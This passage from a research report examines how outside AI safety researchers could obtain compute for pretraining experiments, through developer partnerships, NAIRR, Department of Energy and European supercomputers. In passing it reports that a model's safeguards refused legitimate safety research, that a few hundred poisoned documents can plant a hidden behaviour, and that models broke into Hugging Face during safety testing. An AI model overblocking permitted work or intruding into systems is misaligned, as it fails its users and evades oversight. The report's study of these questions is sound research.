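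Comparing checkpoints makes it hard to isolate a cause, because other things also change between them. Suppose a model starts to give deceptive answers halfway through pretraining, soon after it has read a large batch of stories about deceptive robots. By then it has also become better at understanding questions and has read billions of tokens about other things. Researchers can use the checkpoints to find out when the change happened, but not whether it would have happened without the stories.

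Released models are more informative if the original team built an experiment into them. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) reuses the 8-billion-parameter Hubble models to develop ways to correct benchmark scores when a model has seen some of the questions in training. This required no new pretraining, because Hubble includes a model trained on data with benchmark questions inserted and a matching model trained without them. The two models sometimes gave different answers even to questions that neither had seen, because chance affects carefully matched models too. The researchers removed this source of error from their analysis, which required both models.

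Geodesic and several other groups have released sets of models that differ in one treatment, so later researchers can look for the treatment's effects on behaviours the original team never tested. They can also use old runs as controls or as training data for forecasts. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a method that learns from open-source training runs how test scores develop, instead of assuming a particular curve. Such a method can help predict an ordinary run, but it has no basis for predicting the effect of a treatment that none of the earlier runs included.

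A researcher who wants to test a new treatment can resume training from a checkpoint saved partway through a run. Starting at 60% of the run saves 60% of the compute and lets the researcher directly test what happens if the data changes from that point. But the model has already been trained on the first 60% of the data, and its effects remain, so this method has the same limit as other continued training. The runs with available checkpoints are also far smaller than frontier runs, and the leading American developers do not release their checkpoints.

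### Which substitute suits which question

| Question | Best cheap method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does added text improve a capable model's behaviour? | Continued training of a large open-weight model | Whether earlier exposure would do more |
| How often must a model see a fact or a poisoned document to learn it? | Several experiments in one run | How broad changes to the data behave |
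| Does an effect grow or fade with size? | Scaling ladder, tuned at each size | How large the effect is at the frontier |
| When does a behaviour appear in training? | Released checkpoints | Whether different data would have prevented it |
| What does a model fail to learn if its data omits a subject? | Scaling ladder of models trained from scratch | Whether a frontier-scale model would work it out anyway |
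| Do values last better if a model meets them early? | Small models trained from scratch, with equal doses | Whether the advantage holds at the frontier and after RL |

For the last two questions, even the cheaper method requires pretraining, and the unanswered part matters most to a developer. Minder and colleagues call larger tests of early exposure the most important next step and are already working on them. Training each model with ten times the compute of their 3-billion-parameter runs would cost about $130,000, assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. An outside group with a large grant or free supercomputer time could train several, but each would still use less than 1/5,000 of Grok 4's training compute.

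## Could AI developers run outside researchers' experiments?

AI developers have the chips and training recipes that outside researchers lack, so they could run those researchers' experiments. They have done this a few times, always at their own discretion, and either on small models or late in training. No developer appears to have offered outsiders a share of its pretraining compute.

Even a small share of a developer's research compute would be enough for large experiments. Epoch AI's estimates imply that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 850,000 H100s for research at the end of 2025. One percent of those chips would complete the Manifund plan's 247,500 GPU-hours in 29 hours. Over a year, at 40% utilisation, they would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP. That is enough to train six models (two arms with three seeds each), each with ten times as much compute as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super but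 only about 1/28 as much as Grok 4. At $2 per GPU-hour, setting aside these chips would cost OpenAI about $150 million a year.

### What developers have done so far

A developer can test a published idea on its own initiative, which needs less negotiation than any other arrangement. OpenAI did this with the documents about well-behaved AI. Tice and colleagues published their study in January 2026, and in March OpenAI reported its midtraining test on a much more capable model. OpenAI could simply download the dataset, and Kyle O'Brien, a member of the outside team, commented on OpenAI's work before publication. The outside team got a result they could not have paid for, but OpenAI chose the design. It used only the published documents, which the outside team had put together in about three days to answer a narrow question, whereas a joint plan might have started with better documents.

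In at least one joint pretraining study, the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, Anthropic worked with two British institutes and a University of Oxford group. Anthropic calls it the largest investigation of poisoning to date. But by the standard formula, the largest of its 72 models would cost about $28,000 to train at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation. Tice and colleagues paid more than that for each of their full runs. The joint experiment was unusually careful, but an outside group could have afforded any single run in it.

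Outsiders can also work inside a company temporarily. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists an Anthropic Residency, which pays senior technical people to do research at the company for six weeks to six months. Some safety researchers use the term "partial insiders" for non-employees who have some of the access employees have, such as access to model weights, training data, free compute or decision-makers. A more ambitious proposal would create "pseudo-employees" with company laptops and internal model access but no shares in the company, much as some bank regulators work full-time in the offices of the banks they supervise. For pretraining research, the most important privilege would be permission to change the training data and start a run, which is a much bigger request than permission to examine a finished model.

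The fourth possibility is a formal programme that accepts proposals and gives the best ones a share of training compute. Existing programmes offer much less:

| Programme | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* (applications closed in January 2025) | A chance to test the next models before release |
| Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) | Up to $50,000 in credits for its model-training service, for work on open-weight models |
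| Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* | Free time on a non-profit's cluster of 80 A100s, an older Nvidia chip |

Training one model of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens would take the whole A100 cluster nearly four weeks. *AI labs can boost external safety research* is an earlier list of what six companies had done for outsiders. It includes free credits, mentoring, fine-tuning and downloadable weights, but nothing that would let an outsider alter a pretraining run. For Anthropic, it lists only one researcher with deep access to models.

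### Why late data is easier to ask for

A developer can train a copy of an already pretrained model on an outside researcher's documents and delete the copy if the result is bad. But a change at the start of pretraining affects all the training that follows, and the developer may learn only months later that the change has harmed the model.

Pretraining a model again costs far more than training it on a small amount of additional data. Nemotron 3 Super is a convenient example because its size and training data are public. At 40% utilisation, pretraining it again would take about 1.3 million H100-hours, or $2.5 million. Training it on 340 million additional tokens, the amount OpenAI used, would take about 17 H100-hours, or $35. Real costs would be higher in both cases, but the pretraining run would still be about 70,000 times larger. For a model like Grok 4, a second pretraining run could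 cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Even when the data is added late in pretraining, each arm of the experiment still needs its own expensive fine-tuning and RL. OpenAI had to run these stages three times, and kept the cost down by using a model the size of o4-mini instead of its largest one.

Adding data late in training also requires less disclosure from the developer. An outside researcher can supply a folder of documents without knowing the model's architecture or the rest of its training data. But to remove a subject from pretraining, or spread comments through a tenth of the corpus, the researcher has to know something about that corpus or trust the developer to apply the method properly.

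Data added late in training, however, cannot answer the questions for which outsiders most need a developer's help, such as what a large model would fail to learn from a filtered corpus. Two ways of approaching these questions would cost less than a second frontier-scale run. Developers train many smaller models before a large run, and they could train an extra one with an outsider's intervention, using their ordinary model as the control. A developer could also insert narrow, harmless material, such as invented facts at randomly chosen doses, into a run it already planned. Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments in one run show that this can work on a small model. Nobody seems to have persuaded a developer to try it on a commercial model, and a company would understandably be reluctant to train a product on poisoned documents.

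### What an agreement would have to settle

The developer and the outside researcher would first have to agree on what the researcher supplies. For an experiment that adds text, the researcher would supply a set of documents with a licence, a number of tokens, and instructions about where to insert the documents and what to mix them with. For one that filters text, the researcher would have to supply a program, since the developer's corpus is private. The developer would run the filter on its own machines and report how much text it removed, along with a sample if possible. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* would suit this well because it takes little compute to run.

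An agreement could require a control arm trained on the same amount of unrelated text, which OpenAI's test lacked. In midtraining, this would cost very little beyond another round of post-training. The agreement should also fix the number of seeds, because that is the easiest thing for a busy developer to cut.

The developer and the outside researchers should choose their main measures before training starts. In OpenAI's experiment, the model trained on good documents was the best of the three on two of the agent tests, one about colluding with another AI and one about falsifying logs, and the worst on a test that involved checking long documents. OpenAI averaged the agent tests and found no significant difference. Some of the outside researchers saw the good results as early signs of an effect, because those tests were closer to what their documents covered. Both readings are reasonable,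 but with one run per arm and many tests, a few results will nearly always look good. If they had named two or three tests in advance, they would have had much less to argue about. The outside researchers could also keep some test questions secret until training was over, so that nobody could tune the model to them.

Outside researchers would also need the right to publish. The developer has a legitimate interest in checking a draft for trade secrets, but it should not be able to block a paper because the result is disappointing. Most of this problem could be solved by a fixed review period, after which the researchers could publish anything not on an agreed list of secrets. OpenAI published its negative result voluntarily and said it hoped to encourage further research, but an outsider planning a year's work would want more assurance than that precedent gives.

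Finally, the developer has to protect its methods and model weights. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let the outsider send test questions. It can also report differences between arms without revealing the number of parameters or the training recipe. But secrecy makes the results less useful. If a paper describes a model only as similar to o4-mini, other researchers cannot place it on a scaling ladder or work out why their own replication failed. The outsider also has to trust that the developer trained the arms as agreed, unless the developer lets an auditor check.

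### What outsiders have asked for

Researchers were asking for better access before the current interest in pretraining. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, reviewed published papers and interviewed AI researchers about the access they needed. They identified five kinds of access: getting answers from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internal workings, modifying those workings, and getting background information such as the training data or saved checkpoints. Researchers had dropped some projects because of poor access, including studies of behaviour that only the most capable models show. When they could observe a behaviour, they often could not explain it because they knew too little about how the company had trained the model.

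Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies build a research interface for trusted outsiders. It would include access to "model families", sets of related models that differ systematically in one respect, such as size or fine-tuning. They did not ask companies to train models to an outsider's design. But a family whose members differed only in their pretraining data would be a pretraining experiment, and the researcher would not need to handle the weights.

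By 2026 the debate had shifted towards using the models as research assistants. *Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 post, argues that safety groups outside the companies should have nearly the same access to the best models as employees do. It lists five possible causes of a gap, starting with the most serious: companies may withhold their best models permanently, release them late, restrict them with safeguards, charge too much or limit use, or prevent outsiders from fine-tuning them. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton estimates that Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index from late February to late September 2026.

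According to the access post, such a lag would probably matter more if progress speeds up. In one projection for February 2029, the best internal models make software research 84 times as fast, compared with 9 times for models three months older and 3.3 times for models six months older. The projection uses numbers from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The post warns that it probably overstates the gap, because outsiders will also do work other than software research. Equal access to the best models would help outsiders design pretraining experiments and write the code, but they would still need chips to run them.

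O'Brien, who also wrote the post *Reducing the Resource Gap Between Lab and External Safety Researchers*, faces both problems. While his team at Geodesic Research was negotiating for compute, he was unsure how much the hope of later access to private models should influence its choices. For example, a contract with a European data centre might be riskier than one with an American data centre, and a formal security certification might or might not make a company trust the group. Outsiders could spend a lot of money on requirements that no developer has set.

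### When safeguards block safety research

The access post predicted that safeguards would not be a major obstacle, since its author had not seen outside safety researchers complain about them. Several then complained in the comments, mostly about Claude Fable, a model Anthropic released in 2026 with safeguards covering biology, cybersecurity and AI research. One commenter said cybersecurity safeguards had been a huge problem for research on controlling untrustworthy models, and that Fable refused a broader range of work. Someone at Forethought, a research group that studies AI strategy, had requests blocked fairly often in about five days of use. Another user could not get an answer about a published essay's claim that the human brain is undertrained.

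O'Brien reports that in pretraining research, Fable helped start and monitor training runs without difficulty, but its safeguards flagged ambitious attempts to speed up the training infrastructure, especially analysis of records showing how the GPUs spend their time. The alternative was to use Opus, another Claude model. O'Brien did not yet know how much this would slow the work, but called it the first case where such safeguards might materially affect his safety research. His team has not switched to open-weight models, because tolerating Claude's safeguards is less trouble.

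If better engineering raised utilisation from 30% to 40%, a team would need a quarter fewer GPU-hours for the same experiment. On the Manifund plan, that would save about 62,000 GPU-hours, or $186,000 at the applicants' price.

These are individual reports, some from the first days after release, and nobody has counted how often the safeguards stop legitimate research. But the difficulty is real, because speeding up a safety experiment involves the same work as speeding up any other training run. A filter based only on the task can't separate the two, so it would need information about who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic both have programmes that give vetted users more freedom in cybersecurity, but one commenter on the access post did not recall any equivalent for AI research. A joint study would avoid part of the problem, because the developer's own engineers could do the optimisation.

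### Reserving compute by rule

All of these arrangements depend on a company's goodwill, but some proposals would require developers to use a minimum share of their compute for safety. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including making models more capable, so the main purpose is to slow AI development. A 25% share of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be 425,000 H100s, enough to repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about five weeks.

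A rule like this needs a way to decide what counts as safety research, and companies would have a strong incentive to stretch the definition. Lifland and colleagues would avoid this question by requiring companies to publish all code and outputs from the reserved compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute to improve its products would then be giving those improvements to competitors. Auditors inside the company would check the amounts of compute.

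This would help outside researchers even if they never chose an experiment, because they could study the published results and reuse the code. But a company that had to publish its code might avoid pretraining experiments and fill its safety quota with other work, because a realistic experiment on a frontier-scale model would use much of its secret training recipe. The exceptions to publication would have to be broad enough to allow such experiments and narrow enough that companies could not abuse them.

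Someone also has to give up the compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, built an economic model to compare the two possible sources, customers and capability research, which is work to make models more powerful. In the starting scenario, a company spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers, and reaches AI that outperforms top human experts after 18 months. The speed of progress depends on compute as follows:

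speed of capability research ∝ (capability share × total compute)^½

Suppose the company moves ten percentage points from capability research to safety. The capability share falls from 50% to 40%, and research slows to √(40/50), or 89%, of its former speed. Since total compute doubles every six months in the scenario, the company makes up some of the loss later and reaches the same point after about 19.3 months. Tripling the safety share therefore delays the company by less than six weeks.

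Taking the compute from customers doesn't delay capability research, but customers get less service in the meantime. Which source is better depends on what happens once the capability research is finished. If customers can immediately use the chips this frees, they benefit from it finishing early, so the compute for the extra safety work should come from them. If they can't, a delay does little harm, and capability research should contribute compute too. In the baseline, the answer changes when customers would end up with 63.5% of the compute. It also depends on how much a company already spends on research. Gan notes that, according to one developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, which is enough to make capability research the better source in any case.

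The model also estimates how much safety work would reduce the risk of catastrophe if customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months to support it. A 75% risk under full-speed development would fall to 51%, and a 25% risk would fall to 14%. Gan presents these figures as consequences of a scenario, not as forecasts. They rest on an assumption about how much safety research reduces danger, so they can't be evidence that it does.

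Both proposals concern how much safety research companies do, so a company could meet either target with experiments of its own choosing. Voluntary targets have the same limitation. Gan mentions OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI, and a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A regulator that wanted outsiders to benefit directly would have to reserve part of the safety share for experiments they propose.

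### Would outsiders keep their independence?

A developer that selects the experiments may choose convenient ones, even in good faith, because any company will prefer ideas that are cheap to test and easy to adopt. Geodesic Research already plans for this preference. It looks for simple interventions that it can package and hand to developers, and takes advice from researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on which experiments would be persuasive enough for their companies to follow up. One adviser, Tomek Korbak, led OpenAI's midtraining test. This is a sensible way to get results used, and when Geodesic applied for seed funding, it named poor coordination with developers as one of the two most likely ways it could fail. But if every outside group did the same, few would study problems that developers would prefer to leave alone.

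Developers have published some results that were unwelcome to them. Anthropic helped to show that a few hundred documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a model, which is an awkward finding for any company that trains on web text. OpenAI published a result that gives little support to a method it had hoped would work. However, the idea OpenAI tested came from outsiders, so its failure did not embarrass the company. A harder test of a developer's openness would be an experiment whose bad outcome would reflect on its flagship product. An independent panel could choose among proposals, and a public list of the ones a company turned down, with reasons, would at least let outsiders see any pattern in the refusals.

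Dependence may also discourage criticism, even when no company threatens anyone. In the discussion under the access post, people disagreed about whether METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, should reveal any special access it has. One commenter thought METR had a good reason to stay silent, because companies do not want other groups to ask for the same access. Another was confused that safety researchers were making the companies' arguments for them.

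Groups can reduce the danger by having other sources of support. Geodesic Research gets its money from a philanthropic funder and much of its compute through the UK AI Security Institute. It says it has no commercial stake in any method and works without private information from developers, which leaves it free to publish everything. That freedom would be harder to keep if it came to rely on one company's training runs. Some advocates of partial insiders reply that people overestimate how often researchers lose access because of criticism, and that freedom to criticise is the main advantage of not being an employee. They may be right, but a group that exists to show that a company is reckless can hardly expect that company to lend it chips. It would need a legal right to access, or compute from somewhere else.

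### Security and delay

Developers can reasonably worry that giving more people access creates more ways for secrets to leak. Running the experiment on the developer's own machines removes most of this risk, since the outsider only sends in data and receives test results. It would not protect against an experiment that is itself dangerous. Some of the most informative designs include a model deliberately trained to behave badly, as OpenAI's did. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during safety testing. A frontier-scale model trained to misbehave would need stricter isolation than an ordinary research model, and the developer would have to provide it whether or not an outsider proposed the experiment. One commenter on the access post thought that any access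 to unreleased models might now also require government approval.

Delay is a problem for both sides. Chips running an outsider's experiment can't be used for the developer's next product, and the outsider may spend months negotiating access to a model that is out of date by the time the work begins. Outsiders have usually had to negotiate special access case by case, typically through a sympathetic employee. OpenAI's test appeared only about two months after the paper it followed up, but the test required no contract or second pretraining run. A standing agreement that settled the legal terms and security checks in advance could make joint studies nearly as quick. The timing of experiments that change pretraining itself depends on when the developer starts its next model, and a proposal that arrives a month late may have to wait for the model after that.

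## Could the US National AI Research Resource host a frontier-scale run?

Outside researchers would not need a developer's permission to run experiments on a public supercomputer. However, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the main US programme for sharing such machines with AI researchers, could not host a frontier-scale run. At its estimated 2024 capacity, NAIRR would need more than ten years for a run the size of Grok 4's, even if all its computers could work together on one job, which they cannot. NAIRR has supported safety-relevant pretraining at the scale outside groups usually manage, and the Department of Energy's supercomputers could support experiments about 200 times larger.

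### A pilot built on borrowed computers

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US government agency that funds basic research, launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and private partners. Universities and agencies contribute time on machines they already run, and companies contribute cloud credits, software and models. The pilot did not build a supercomputer of its own. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI and Anthropic as partners that provide only finished models, not chips for training.

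The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but is now becoming permanent. On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years to run an operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre's duties include coordinating the organisations that provide resources, building a single web portal, and training and supporting users (Bruch 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*).

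None of this adds chips, because the call for proposals, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), rules out using the award to buy or operate the computers that researchers use for their projects. Even if the centre could spend all $35 million on renting H100s at $2 an hour, it would get 17.5 million GPU-hours, about a twentieth of what it took to train Grok 4.

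### What a project receives

Applicants write a proposal of up to three pages that shows how they calculated the computing time they need. At least two reviewers read it, and a committee with a representative of every provider then matches successful projects to machines, sometimes granting less time than requested. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) tells applicants to expect a decision within three months, then one to three weeks to set up access. A project must use its computing time within 12 months. Smaller start-up projects last up to three months and get an answer in two weeks.

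The NAIRR Pilot sets no formal limit on the size of a request, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, but the known awards are mostly small. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports an award of 5,000 hours on a Texas machine to the group of Nobel laureate David Baker. The University of Utah reported that a project on compressing language models received 20,000 hours on a machine in Illinois. Michael and Middelkoop's example of an excellent request is for 50,000 GPU-hours, spread over 200 training runs.

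Many teams share the total. The first open call drew more than 150 requests, according to Antypas (2024) in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot*, and the pilot accepted 35 projects. By September 2026 it had served about 900 research teams and educators, or roughly 360 a year. The federally supported machines on Dahan and colleagues' list have 1,360 H100-class chips. If NAIRR had all of those chips' time for a year and divided it equally among 360 recipients, each would get about 33,000 GPU-hours, enough to train two of the 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance*. In practice NAIRR has less to share, because other programmes use the same machines. The 456 chips listed for DeltaAI in Illinois are the whole machine, judging by information from ACCESS, a separate NSF programme that also allocates time on it. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used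 DeltaAI through ACCESS.

The largest offer to a single project appears to be one from Microsoft. UCF's *New NAIRR Deep Partnership Opportunity with Microsoft Azure* (2025) describes up to three projects with as much as $3.5 million in cloud credits each. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cover pretraining a model like Nemotron 3 Super once, but not a control run as well, and Microsoft's prices may be higher. Microsoft was most interested in drug discovery, new materials and chip design, but accepted proposals on other subjects. Teams had to spend the credits within about nine months of the application deadline.

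### The safety project that pretrained on NAIRR

The clearest example of safety-relevant pretraining on NAIRR is *Hubble*, a set of models for studying memorisation. Its team at the University of Southern California and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems used about 200,000 A100 GPU-hours, the largest NAIRR allocation that these sources report in hours. NVIDIA provided a dedicated 64-chip cluster through its cloud service, on which 200,000 GPU-hours would take about 130 days.

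The allocation was large enough for experiments that need several complete models. The team trained six 1-billion-parameter models that differed only in when the inserted passages appeared in training. When the passages appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had forgotten them. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more of them than one trained on them throughout. A developer could protect privacy by putting sensitive text early in training.

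*Hubble*'s largest runs took 2.5 × 10²² FLOP each, slightly more than one model in *Deep Ignorance* and about 1/20,000 of the compute used for Grok 4. NAIRR gave a university team free use of chips that other outside groups had to pay for or get elsewhere, but it did not let the team work at a larger scale. According to January 2026 slides by Dahan and colleagues, the NVIDIA cloud service that hosted *Hubble* was paused.

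Other safety researchers use NAIRR for work on existing models. For instance, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), a study of the side effects of alignment training, acknowledges a NAIRR allocation.

### How fast is the whole pool?

The usual figure for the pilot's capacity is 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. It comes from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which added up the computers available in April 2024. Supercomputer rankings normally use 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16-bit arithmetic, which is much faster on the same chips. CSET converted its figures to 16 bits, so the estimate suits AI training. It also assumed that every chip runs at full speed. At 40% utilisation:

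3.77 × 10¹⁸ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP a day

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (1.3 × 10²³) ≈ 3,800 days, or about ten and a half years

CSET equates the pool to about 5,000 H100s. Dividing the pool's total peak speed by the H100 peak speed used so far gives about 3,800. The figures probably differ because CSET used a slower version of the chip, but the difference does not affect the calculation above.

A bigger problem is that one machine, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, provided 87.5% of this capacity and was due to shut down in October 2024. Without it, the 2024 pool would need about 84 years. Newer machines have since made up part of the loss. The 1,360 H100-class chips on the 2026 list have a combined peak of about 1.3 exaFLOPS and would take 29 years. Older chips and commercial contributions would shorten this, but not enough to matter. Voltage Park's *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding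 Access to AI Research Resources* announces a gift of one million H100-hours to the whole pilot, about 1/350 of what a run the size of Grok 4's would need.

Peak speed also overstates how much computing the pilot could allocate, because other science takes up much of the time on most of these machines. CSET estimated that the 2024 allocations to AI projects came to 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, again assuming full speed, which is as much as the whole pool could do in ten days.

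In theory, the pool was close to frontier scale when the pilot began. CSET calculated that the pool, running at full speed, could have repeated the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, in 64 days. Since then the pool has lost its largest machine, and training GPT-6 Astra took nearly 50 times as much compute as training GPT-4.

### Why many sites do not make one machine

Even the ten-year figure is theoretical, because no training run could use the whole pool efficiently. In ordinary training, each chip processes a different part of a batch of text and works out how the parameters should change. The chips must then combine their results before starting the next batch. Supercomputers have special networks to do this quickly, and *Hubble*'s cluster had a connection of 200 gigabits a second for every chip.

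Connections between sites are much slower relative to the number of chips they serve. Suppose two sites train a trillion-parameter model over a shared link of 100 gigabits a second. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 2 terabytes at every step, which takes 160 seconds. *Hubble*'s longest runs had 238,500 steps, so the transfers alone for a run of that length would take more than 14 months. Some methods exchange results less often, but they change the training procedure, and the managers of every site would still have to free their machines at the same time.

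The pool also contains many kinds of hardware, so in a single run across the pool, H100s would have to wait for chips several years older. Some of NAIRR's specialised AI systems need their own software, and one, made by Groq, is designed to run finished models, not train them. The largest group of H100-class chips in one place is the 608 in Vista, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Vista alone would need about 66 years to repeat Grok 4's training.

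### The Department of Energy's machines

The most powerful public computers in the US belong to the Department of Energy. NAIRR projects could use a few of its systems, including Summit, but scientists normally apply for its largest machines through the department's own competitions. One such competition, INCITE, awards computing time to research that needs the fastest machines. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *AI Initiative projects receive NAIRR, INCITE awards for foundation models* describes teams that used the two programmes to train models for weather, turbulence and medical imaging.

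The table compares these machines with the NAIRR pool. The speeds of Frontier and Aurora are based on their makers' specifications, and every row assumes 40% utilisation.

| Computers | Peak 16-bit speed (exaFLOPS) | Time for a run the size of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pool, April 2024 | 3.77 | 10.5 years |
| The same pool without Summit | 0.47 | 84 years |
| NAIRR's H100-class chips, January 2026 | 1.3 | 29 years |
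| Frontier, at Oak Ridge | about 14 | 2.7 years |
| Aurora, at Argonne | about 53 | 9 months |

The figure for Aurora is probably too optimistic. Aurora uses Intel chips, and 40% utilisation would be hard to reach because most training software was written for Nvidia chips. Still, Aurora might complete a run of this size in a year or two if one project had the entire machine.

No project can get that much time through ordinary channels. Another of the department's competitions, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), caps requests for each machine. The DOE Office of Science's *ALCC Allocation Request Cap* limits requests to 2 million node-hours on Frontier, where each node has four AMD accelerators. Staff reject larger requests without review. An earlier version of the page allowed 5.5 million. The limit on Aurora is also 2 million, up from 1.38 million.

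An award at the Frontier limit would deliver about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. That is less than 1% of Grok 4's training compute, but nearly 200 times the compute used to train one of the 6.9-billion-parameter safety models. It would be enough to pretrain both a model the size of Nemotron 3 Super and its control. For a US safety group that wants to pretrain at a larger scale, such an award looks like a better option than NAIRR, if reviewers accept a safety experiment as a good use of a machine built mainly for scientific simulation.

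The Department of Energy plans much larger machines. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a system with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to be built at Argonne with Nvidia and Oracle, but gave no completion date. Based on Nvidia's specifications, Solstice could repeat Grok 4's training in about two months at 40% utilisation. Equinox, a smaller companion planned with 10,000 of the same chips, would need about 20 months. Both are meant for scientific and national priorities, and the department expects the companies that invest in such machines to use them too.

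### Public money for open models

NSF also pays for open models directly. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia committed $152 million over five years, about half from each, to a project to build open models for science. The project is led by the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit that develops the OLMo models. If the whole sum were spent on renting chips at $2 an hour each, it would buy about a fifth of the compute used for Grok 4, but much of the money will have to cover staff, data and smaller experiments.

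The money could help outside researchers even though it is not for safety research. If the institute's staff agreed to train a second copy of a planned model with a safety intervention, the ordinary model could serve as a free control, as OLMo-2-1B did for Bordt and Pawelczyk. This would cut the experiment's cost by about half.

### Chips are not the only shortage

A training run also needs its chips for a long time without interruption. A maximum ALCC award on Frontier would occupy the whole machine for about nine days, or a tenth of it for about three months. Supercomputer centres usually divide such an award into many shorter jobs, each of which waits in a queue. A team can save a checkpoint at the end of each job and resume from it, so interruptions don't ruin a run, but they can make it take much longer. *Hubble*'s dedicated cluster avoided this. NVIDIA describes its contribution to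 the pilot as at least four nodes, reserved for one project for at least a month. This suits pretraining much better than the same number of hours in a shared queue, even though four nodes contain only 32 chips.

Engineers are scarce too. The *Hubble* team thanks three people at EleutherAI and three at NVIDIA for advice on choosing training software, and another five at the San Diego centre and NVIDIA for keeping the system running. NSF funded some of this kind of help separately, according to UC San Diego's *San Diego Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant to Enable AI Research*. NAIRR does not pay applicants' own staff, and its reviewers look for experience at a similar scale, which few outside groups have. The new operations centre could help most here, since user support is part of its job. But researchers' comments in Antypas's presentation suggest that needs vary. One researcher says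 university groups barely have enough computing to train the smallest models, and another asks for a lot of guidance.

Nobody at NAIRR appears to have the authority to commit its computers to a single experiment. NSF and the operations centre can coordinate providers, but the providers decide how much time to contribute. NAIRR's rules also require everyone who uses an allocation to work through an organisation based in the US, which excludes British safety groups such as Geodesic Research. Projects must make their results openly available, so a team that trained a model to behave badly, or to know a great deal about pathogens, would need an exception to keep the model private.

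Political support can also change. The pilot began under an executive order from President Biden, and the Trump administration has continued it, but renewal of the operations centre depends on performance, priorities and available funds. Government Executive reports that NSF has terminated research grants since April 2025, including some on detecting deepfakes. Even if Solstice is built as announced, the Department of Energy would have to give one safety experiment the entire machine for about two months to match Grok 4's training compute, and another two months for the control run.

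## Can European research supercomputers host larger runs?

European research supercomputers can host runs hundreds of times larger than any that outside safety researchers have done, though still far below frontier scale. In 2025, two Swiss universities and a public computing centre trained a 70-billion-parameter model with about 300 times the compute of a 6.9-billion-parameter model built for safety research. British safety researchers already pretrain on a supercomputer half the size of the Swiss one, but the largest reported award to a safety group was about 2% of the smaller machine's time for three months.

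### How a safety group got time on Isambard-AI

Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025. It is the largest part of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's counterpart to NAIRR. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. Each GH200 combines a CPU with a GPU of the H100 generation, so the H100's peak speed is a fair guide to the GH200's performance.

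Geodesic Research got its time through the UK AI Security Institute, which has its own capacity to give out. Planning slides from STFC (2024), a British research agency, list the institute among the holders of shares in the machine, and the UK government guaranteed it dedicated computing in the *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). The institute's partners can therefore get time without competing against cancer researchers and fusion physicists. The institute also works closely with Geodesic. David Africa, an institute employee, is Geodesic's research sponsor and a co-author of *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice et al.), which the institute lists among its own research.

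Geodesic Research had $500,000 worth of computing time for the first quarter of 2026. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is 250,000 GPU-hours, enough to run about 115 GPUs for the whole quarter or the entire machine for two days. The institute had also given two of Geodesic's founders a cash grant of $124,660 for an earlier project. Geodesic said at the time that it was short of staff, not computing.

The institute used Isambard-AI for its own research too, including the poisoning study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. This is the only European arrangement known to have given an outside safety group enough free computing for repeated pretraining runs. It depends on one government body's interest, much as a joint study with a developer depends on the developer's.

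### What the whole machine could do

If one project had 5,000 of the chips to itself and used them at 40% of their peak speed, it could perform

5,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP a day

| Training run | FLOP | Time on 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens | 2.3 × 10²² | 3 hours |
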